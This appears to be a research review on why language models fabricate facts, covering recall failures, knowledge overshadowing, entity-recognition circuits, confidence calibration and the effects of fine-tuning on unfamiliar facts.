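Some apparent recall failures are only formatting failures. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a base model answered correctly and its fine-tuned version seemingly got wrong. In 77% of cases, the fine-tuned model's answer was too wordy or in the wrong format for exact-match grading. Showing it four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the answers. Formatting is less likely to explain the WikiProfile results, because the WikiProfile grader accepts different wordings and the models did about equally well on formal and everyday versions of the questions.

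### Facts outside Wikipedia

Even the rare facts in WikiProfile are not very rare. Each appears near the top of a Wikipedia article, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as training text. Other websites also copy and translate its articles. An ordinary district court judgment, a local by-law or a detail in the methods section of a specialist paper may appear only once in the training text. The high encoding rate therefore may not hold in the subjects where fabrication is worst. The study's articles cover nine topics, but its analysis separates facts by popularity and by direction and doesn't compare topics, so it can't show whether recall fails more often in geography than in science, for example.

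Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested material with a wider range of coverage: US share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked models to give each figure and to judge whether a proposed figure was correct. Models could do neither where coverage was thinnest. With more coverage they could recognise the right figure but often not produce it, and with more still they could do both. Models could do both for earlier years of share prices than of basketball scores, and never fully managed it for lottery numbers.

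GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones, but also 12% of the false ones. If the 12% reflects how often it accepts a score without knowing, it recognised about 68% of the scores, 18 points more than it recalled. This gap is clear evidence of failed recall outside Wikipedia, but the estimate also implies that about a third of the scores were missing or stored too weakly to recognise.

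The same researchers trained eight smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to produce the fact before they lost the ability to recognise it.

These results weaken the distinction between a fact the model never stored and one it stored but can't recall. A model seems to store some facts more strongly than others. If it has seen a fact only a few times, it may be able to use it to complete a familiar passage but not to answer a question without that context. Failed recall would then be partly a result of the fact's rarity in the training data, not a competing explanation for fabrication. The older view that the model never learned the fact still looks right for the rarest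 facts, and it fits GPT-4o's lower multiple-choice scores on the least cited papers in Zhong and colleagues' test.

### When a common association displaces a rarer one

A fact may also be hard to recall because a similar, more common one interferes with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, called this effect knowledge overshadowing and found it even in models trained only on true statements. In a later example, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". The country's name is so closely associated with its leader that the model answered almost as if the word "singer" were absent.

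To measure the effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial pairs of statements. The two statements in a pair shared most of their tokens but differed in a distinguishing part and in the answer. One type of statement appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then counted how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer when it was correct. This rate, R, followed the formula

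R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio of common statements to rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

The rate also rose when the distinguishing part was short compared with the shared text, as with the single word "singer". Surprisingly, it rose with model size too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so merge similar statements more readily.

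If this holds for ordinary text, how often a fact appears in the training data is not enough to predict whether a model will get it right. A model may have read about a minor composer's fifth symphony hundreds of times and still answer with details of Beethoven's. Subjects with a few dominant names and many lesser-known ones with similar descriptions would be especially prone to this error.

The formula comes from artificial sequences of nearly identical paired statements, so it can't be used to estimate error rates for real subjects. In Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of scientists, the more famous scientist did not tend to displace the other, which also counts against a simple version of the idea.

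### When thinking helps, and when it adds guesses

Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall without thinking, and less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11, which cut the gap between them from 21 points to about 12. In GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

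These gains seem odd, because a question about where a band first played doesn't require any working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for them, the first of which is extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 21% without thinking to 26%, and on a set of simpler questions from 46% to 55%. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the length mattered. But very long filler was counterproductive, and no amount of filler fully matched real reasoning.

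The other reason is that related facts can lead the model to the right one. With thinking turned off, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When thinking was on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its own reasoning, with the answer removed, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

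This kind of recall works better when the intermediate facts are true. When every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was correct, 41% of final answers on SimpleQA Verified were right, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, which exaggerates the difference, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Thinking may therefore help less in subjects where the model also gets the surrounding facts wrong.

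Longer reasoning does not always make answers more accurate. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that making them reason for longer did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often newer models produced the right figure.

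Longer thinking changed how often some models answered. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, went from low to high effort, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with longer thinking, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it abstained rather than answering correctly.

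Calderon and colleagues could not have detected a model switching from "I don't know" to a false answer, because their grades leave abstentions out. This switch makes a model look worse in Zhao and colleagues' results, but both responses may count as failures in WikiProfile.

gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher had received an honour from an AI association. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a list of fellows that it could not consult, and became "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

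## Can a model tell which subjects it does not know?

A language model can only partly tell which subjects it does not know. Models have internal signals for whether they recognise a name, and these signals affect whether they answer or decline. But a model can recognise a name without having the fact someone asks for, so it may decline a question about an unknown person yet fabricate an answer about a famous one. A model's confidence is also often a poor warning, because it can stay high in obscure subjects where accuracy is very low.

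### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found signals of this kind in two small Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on the names of known items, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and others almost only on the names of unknown ones, such as the invented *20 Angry Men*. The same features distinguished known from unknown items in all four categories. The researchers left out items that fell between these two groups, so the features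 would probably separate known from unknown less cleanly in ordinary use.

These features also affect whether a model declines to answer. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-item feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, even one about where LeBron James was born. When they removed the feature's influence, it declined far less often. Asked for the birthday of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the model normally declined, but with the known-item feature strengthened it gave 1 August 1994. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added signal was also about twice as strong as the model's normal activity at that point, so the experiments show that these features can control whether a model declines, but not how much they normally do so.

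Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features influenced the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to declining to answer. Strengthening the unknown-item feature also affected recall, because the parts of the network that retrieve facts then paid less attention to the name, even when the model knew the item. Zhong and colleagues found that a model's activity before it answers reflects a paper's citation count, which also suggests an internal measure of familiarity.

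Models do not report this signal reliably. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for ones it did not know.

### How a familiar name switches off declining

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, describes a circuit that could explain this behaviour. The researchers traced which features strengthened or suppressed one another while Claude 3.5 Haiku processed a prompt.

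When they used the model to continue plain text, as a base model does, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, but a sentence like that normally ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it had no definitive record of him. The circuit works roughly as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Declining is therefore the default.
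2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them and the model declines.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan instead, it activates features specific to Jordan, which in turn activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

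To test this account, Anthropic's researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects.

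The same circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the details are not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

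Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features in the question about Karpathy, the model eventually declined to answer. Recognising the name seems to have led the model to answer as though it could name a paper. This is a single case in one model, so it illustrates how such an error can happen but not how often.

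### When the name is familiar but the details are not

If this circuit is typical, models should fabricate most often when they recognise a name but lack the details, and less often when they don't recognise the name. Results from Fan and colleagues' short questions about obscure and made-up things support this. Models declined to answer more often when the thing did not exist than when it was real but very obscure.

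Some models still often fabricate answers about things that do not exist. On *PhantomBench*, which asks about non-existent concepts, Gemma 3 fabricated in 73% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7%. The models that declined these questions most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so part of their advantage is general caution. Models invented an answer 33% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly said it existed only 16% of the time when asked directly whether it did. A question about meaning implies that the concept exists, and models often answer as if it does.

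Even when every name is unfamiliar, how often a model fabricates depends on the type of fact requested. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented people and things, using 15 relations such as the instrument a person plays. A relation is linear if one simple operation turns a model's representation of the person or thing into its representation of the answer. This operation produces a plausible answer whether the person or thing is real or invented. The models fabricated answers instead of declining more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. A field that involves many highly linear relations could therefore have more fabrication even if its names are no more familiar.

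Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured errors about names and details separately in *KGHaluBench*. They drew random people, places, works and other items from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each. The overview had to include three specific facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. An automated check compared the overview with a description of the item to see whether the model was writing about the right thing. If it was, a second check marked each of the three facts.

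Among overviews that were not refusals, 55% of those from the smallest models (8 to 32 billion parameters) failed the first check, compared with 12% of those from the larger proprietary models. The share of wrong details fell much less, from about 52% to about 27%. Even among the stronger models, about 40% of the overviews that passed the first check had exactly one wrong fact, and such overviews are hard to distrust because most of their content is right.

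| Model | Declined | Failed the first check, as share of other responses | Details marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 60% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |

Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each described the right thing in 38.8% of their responses. Llama declined much more often and so described the wrong thing less often, but both got the same share of details wrong. GPT-5 mini declined half the questions and GPT-4.1 almost none, but they also got nearly the same share of details wrong. One would expect this if declining depends mainly on whether the model recognises the name.

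The benchmark is a weaker test of the circuit than it appears from these figures. The questions included a person's dates or an item's type, which helps a model identify the subject. Robertson and colleagues also marked a detail wrong if the model left it out, so some of the wrong details are omissions rather than fabrications. A model that gave a good overview and admitted not knowing the children's names would be penalized as much as one that invented them. The automated check of the overview agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, and the check of the facts 88%.

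### Why some errors look like recall from inside

Recognizing a subject could also lead a model to give a true fact about it that does not answer the question. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer Chicago, where Obama lived and taught, instead of Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls these associated errors and distinguishes them from errors detached from the subject. A detached error might be naming Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, whom the model has no information about.

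Researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 sentences based on Wikidata facts to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, because it depended heavily on the name. They classed the rest as detached. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 detached ones.

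The mix depended strongly on the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Detached errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

These figures are shares of all answers. As a share of errors alone, associated errors rise from about 1% for the least popular subjects to 29% (14 out of 48) for the most popular. Even for the most popular subjects, detached errors are more than twice as common as associated ones, at least in this small model.

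The cut-off probably undercounts associated errors. It is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it, and some of the errors classed as detached may rely on the name as much as those answers do.

Associated errors look like recall because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. Earlier research found that a model recalls a fact in three stages. The early layers gather information about the subject where its name appears in the prompt, the middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers pick out the answer. Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors involve all three stages about as strongly as correct answers do. In both cases, the model also concentrates its probability on a few possible answers. The model draws on real information about Obama but picks out the wrong part of it.

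In detached errors, much less information about the person reaches the end of the prompt. The model's internal state there depends mostly on the wording of the question, so it looks similar for different unknown people, and the model spreads its probability over many answers. These patterns make detached errors easier to detect.

The similarity at the second stage partly results from the definition of associated errors, because the researchers used that flow of information to define them. But disrupting the first and last stages also affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, which the definition does not guarantee.

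The researchers then tried to detect errors from the model's internal activity, the probability of its answer, or the subject's page views. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error, so guessing scores 0.5. For LLaMA, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 on detached errors but only from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, where the probability of the answer did no better than guessing (0.49).

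Training the model to decline had the same weakness. After training on detached errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions that had led to detached errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It declined about as many (29.5%) of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the rate for associated errors only to 33%.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity shows whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, but not whether the result is true. They tested two small open models on single-sentence completions, without letting them reason first. A model that reasons might list what it has stored about Obama and distinguish his connection to Chicago from his birthplace.

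### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy?

Researchers measure a model's confidence by checking the probability it assigns to its answer or by asking it to state its confidence as a number. A well-calibrated model that is right about 40% of the time on common diseases and 5% on very rare ones should be about 40% confident in its answers on the first group and 5% on the second.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested this case with the records of 2,000 patients. They gave each model a list of a patient's symptoms and asked for five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The accuracy of the first diagnosis in eight small open models fell from around 40% for the less rare diseases to 5% or less for the rarest. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.42 to 0.73. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence,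 stated confidence fell by only a few percentage points while accuracy fell by about 35.

This is the most direct evidence that confidence does not track accuracy in thinly covered subjects, but the researchers measured how rare each disease is among people, not in training data, so the thin coverage is an assumption. Diagnosis also requires reasoning from symptoms, so the models may have failed for reasons other than missing facts.

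A model's confidence can be far too high and still help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen-32B was badly overconfident about the rarest diseases, but its confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.90. For some of the other models, confidence separated them at close to chance level.

Even perfect sorting by confidence can't help much when few answers are correct. If a model is right on a share *p* of cases and a doctor accepts only the share *c* in which the model is most confident, the accuracy of the accepted answers cannot exceed *p/c*. The best of the eight small models was right on 4.6% of the rarest diseases, so if the doctor accepts its most confident tenth, at most 46% of those diagnoses can be right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was right on 22% when it reasoned first, so all of its most confident tenth could be right.

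The confidence a model states may not match the probability it assigns to its answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models answered 16% to 29% of hard multiple-choice questions correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability they assigned to their answers. The gap between stated confidence and probability was widest when the probability was spread over many options, which is when a warning would be most useful.

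Models' probabilities are biased towards familiar answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular their chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. Much of that fall comes from the test's design, because most versions made the wrong options more popular than the right one. But missing knowledge can't explain all the errors. In the version with the most popular wrong options, five models chose correctly on only 52% of the questions they had answered correctly without options.

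*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same bias in open questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Across six models, the average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared in the same Wikipedia documents as the subject. For example, a film's producer may appear with its title as often as its director does. Such wrong answers resemble the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found.

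For basketball players, this relation disappeared, probably because few documents mention both a player and a birthplace. GPT-3.5 instead kept naming the same well-known cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. For films, the directors it wrongly named were typically less famous than the true ones. A bias towards famous answers therefore explains overconfidence better in some subjects than in others.

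Some models decline more often when a subject is obscure, which can keep the answers they do give about equally reliable. In Bang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet each declined about 57% of the questions overall. As the Wikipedia pages behind the questions became more obscure, the share of Llama's answers that were wrong stayed fairly steady, while Claude's rose. Only Llama declined enough additional questions to roughly offset its weaker knowledge of obscure subjects.

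### Confidence in different subjects

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers across subjects. In the study, 33 models answered up to 1,500 exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The average AUROC, which measures this separation, was highest for applied and professional subjects, at 0.75, and lowest for natural science and formal reasoning, at about 0.66.

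Applied and professional subjects also had the lowest accuracy, 83%, while the humanities had the highest, 92%. The models' confidence was therefore a better guide to their errors in the subjects where they made the most errors, so a developer can't assume that confidence is less informative in subjects where accuracy is lower.

The ranking was reliable only in placing applied subjects at the top and science and formal reasoning near the bottom. Many models made so few errors in each group that their results changed greatly with the choice of questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested four models on trivia questions. Confidence was also least informative in science and technology for all four, and most informative in popular culture for three.

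Training can make a model better at predicting whether it will answer correctly, but the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to make this prediction for factual questions. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training examples, but in other domains they tracked how consistently the model answered. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong birthplace would therefore look reliable.

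Even when a model's confidence is informative, it may reflect how hard a question is for models in general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that one model's estimate of difficulty predicted other models' performance about as well as its own. Such an estimate can identify an obscure subject, but it would miss a gap in one model's knowledge of a subject most models know well.

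Newer models are somewhat less confident in their wrong answers. Cacioli examined 80 questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Its successor, Opus 4.5, answered 35% of them correctly. On the rest, its average confidence was 81, compared with 89 for Opus 4.1.

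## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts make models fabricate?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it give more false answers, at least in experiments on small and mid-sized models. The model can forget facts it used to recall, and it can learn to give specific answers to questions it can't answer correctly. The second effect probably matters more for differences between subjects, because it produces the most false answers in the subjects the model knows least about.

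Fine-tuning may teach a model to fabricate even if every answer in the training set is true. For example, a supervised fine-tuning set might include a question about a village councillor's birthday, along with the correct date. If the date was not in the pretraining text, the example can't teach the model to retrieve it from memory, but it can teach the model to answer such questions with a date. This idea predates the experiments. The researcher Leo Gao raised it as a worry in a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, did so in a 2023 lecture.

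### New facts in, old facts out

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model of the time. They used short questions built from Wikidata facts, such as where a person was born. To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it after ten different sets of four worked examples. Each time they recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. The results sorted the questions into four categories:

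| Category | Result | Share of questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
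| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions each, with correct answers. The sets had the same mix of question types and differed only in their share of Unknown questions. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

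The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. When training stopped there, deleting the Unknown examples from the training set barely changed its accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the Unknown examples and its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

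Gekhman and colleagues summarised this in a formula fitted to all their training runs. K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of Unknown examples that it has learned:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

If the model completely learns a set that is half known and half Unknown, K and U are both 0.5 and the formula predicts 36.4% accuracy. The measured accuracy after 50 passes was 38.8%. If training stops when the model has learned all the known examples but only enough Unknown ones to make up 5% of the set, the formula predicts 40.1%. The measured accuracy at the best stopping point was 43.0%. Both predictions are a few points too low, but the predicted fall in accuracy is about the right size. The model answered every test question, so each correct answer it lost became a wrong one.

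A fall of four points looks small because the test includes many questions that the model could never answer. The damage is clearer on HighlyKnown questions, which cover the facts the model knew best. A model trained only on Unknown examples got 96% of them right at the best stopping point, but only 56% after 50 passes.

Training only on the most familiar facts was not ideal either. A model trained on HighlyKnown examples reached 40.5% accuracy overall, while one trained on MaybeKnown examples reached 43.6%, mainly because it did better on other half-known facts. Fine-tuning seems to help a model use knowledge it recalls unreliably, but only if the training set includes such facts.

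The harm extended to types of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. The coefficient on U for these questions was −3.0 instead of −8.3, so the harm was about a third as large. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

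### The blind guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed how such a habit could form. A model can use what it has stored to better predict the answers to familiar training questions. It lacks that knowledge for unfamiliar ones, but it can still improve its predictions a little by learning what their answers usually look like. The researchers call the result an intelligent "blind guess", meaning the mix of answers that would score best across all the unfamiliar training examples if the model ignored the questions. They expected the model to fall back on the same guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

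Researchers tested how unfamiliar training examples affect a model's answers by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also spread evenly, the predictions moved towards an even split across all four letters as new questions became less familiar.

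A second experiment compared three training sets of trivia questions. The first gave the true answer to every question, the second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the third put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions. The model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. With randomly placed labels, the model abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. Matching the "I don't know" labels to gaps in the model's knowledge therefore mattered more than the number of labels.

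PaLM 2-S behaved in much the same way. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the Unknown half of a training set as "I don't know", the model answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. That is about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the true answers. The relabelling lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed more than half of the wrong answers. With the relabelled data, training for 50 passes no longer made the model's answers less reliable.

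A model fine-tuned on detailed examples gives detailed answers even when it is guessing. One of Kang's models, fine-tuned on plot summaries, was asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show. It incorrectly described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy.

The reward models that score responses during reinforcement learning can also learn to guess blindly. When the unfamiliar responses in a reward model's training data all had high scores, it gave high scores to unfamiliar responses whether or not they were true. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on samples from its own base model, whose claims about unfamiliar things are mostly false. In biographies, 47% of the claims were true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and 64% with their more cautious one.

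### Copied behaviour, lack of space or interference

Blind guessing explains why a model answers questions it has no answer to, but it doesn't obviously explain why PaLM 2-S began to make mistakes on facts it had reliably gotten right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studied only this loss, counting an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong and the model got the same question right before fine-tuning.

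Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones and tested it on other well-known facts. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. In a run with no unknown facts it ended at 96%. The researchers compared three explanations:

- Copied behaviour: fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. The damage should then be similar for any unknown facts, whatever they are about.
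- Capacity: new facts take up space and push old ones out. The damage should be spread broadly and should grow with the number of new facts.
- Interference: the model represents similar things in similar ways, so learning about one disturbs what it has stored about the other. The damage should be concentrated on old facts that resemble the new ones.

In one experiment, a model learned the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions, countries and training were the same, and the model learned the new facts completely in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million places with name-like names, but by no more than 4 points after training on a million with identifiers. Replacing the real countries with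 invented ones or random labels made almost no difference, so the drop depended on the similarity of the places rather than the similarity of the answers.

The researchers also tried two steps in between, replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of place were to those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They then trained on 10,000 places of each kind:

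| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to explain by a shortage of storage space, because a million identifiers also have to be stored. They are also evidence against the simplest version of the copied-behaviour explanation, in which training on any unknown fact teaches the model to answer carelessly everywhere.

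They are much weaker evidence against the version that Kang and colleagues support. A model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from the name of a town, so it could learn to guess when it sees such a string without also guessing about real places like Milan. The experiment with invented places also tested only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, while copied behaviour mainly concerns questions that a model can't answer. The experiment shows that interference is the main cause of forgetting in this setting, but it doesn't show what causes fabrication.

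### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each place x has a key k_x, a list of d numbers that represents it inside the model. Each country y has an output direction u_y. The memory W is a grid of numbers made by adding up, for every stored fact, the direction of the answer multiplied by the key of the place. The score of country y for place x is

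s_y(x) = u_y · W k_x

and the model answers with the country that scores highest.

Training on a new place j with answer a adds a term to W that raises the score of a whenever the key is k_j. Because all facts share the same W, this also changes the scores for an old place h:

change in s_y(h) = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the country directions, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each country. The bracketed term determines which countries gain and which lose, and is the same for every old place. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change reaches place h.

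Suppose a model scores Italy 2 points higher than Greece for Milan, and learning one new Greek place raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 0.5 for that place. If the new place's overlap with Milan is 0.7, learning it also reduces Italy's lead for Milan by 0.35, so six such places are enough to change the answer. If the overlap is 0.05, it takes more than 80.

In the experiment, the new places belonged to many countries, so their effects partly cancelled out. The typical disturbance to an old fact then grows with the square root of the number of new facts M:

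disturbance ∝ η × r × √(M/d)

where r is the typical overlap. A hundred times as many new facts cause ten times the disturbance. The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, so facts with a narrow lead should go first. They did. Facts that the model had got right only some of the time fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for facts it had always got right.

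However, the formula does not work with the measured similarities. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 give 0.45 × 1,000 = 450, while ten thousand name-like places with an overlap of 0.71 give 0.71 × 100 = 71. The identifiers should have caused about six times the disturbance, but they reduced scores by at most 4 points, while the names reduced them by 10.3. Cosine similarity may overstate the overlap that matters, or the square-root rule may be wrong. The derivation also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but the answers for the invented places came from a limited set of countries. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is best read as a reason why similar names should do more harm, not as a way to calculate how much.

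### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, a developer should be able to prevent it without giving up on new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full set, adding a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the frozen copy's:

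total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × (difference from the frozen copy)

With λ set to 1, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well. This fits the associative-memory account, because such a penalty treats all changes to W alike, whether or not they would disturb Milan. Limiting the first penalty to the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as the full version, while limiting it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The protection therefore comes from preserving the model's ranking of the plausible answers.

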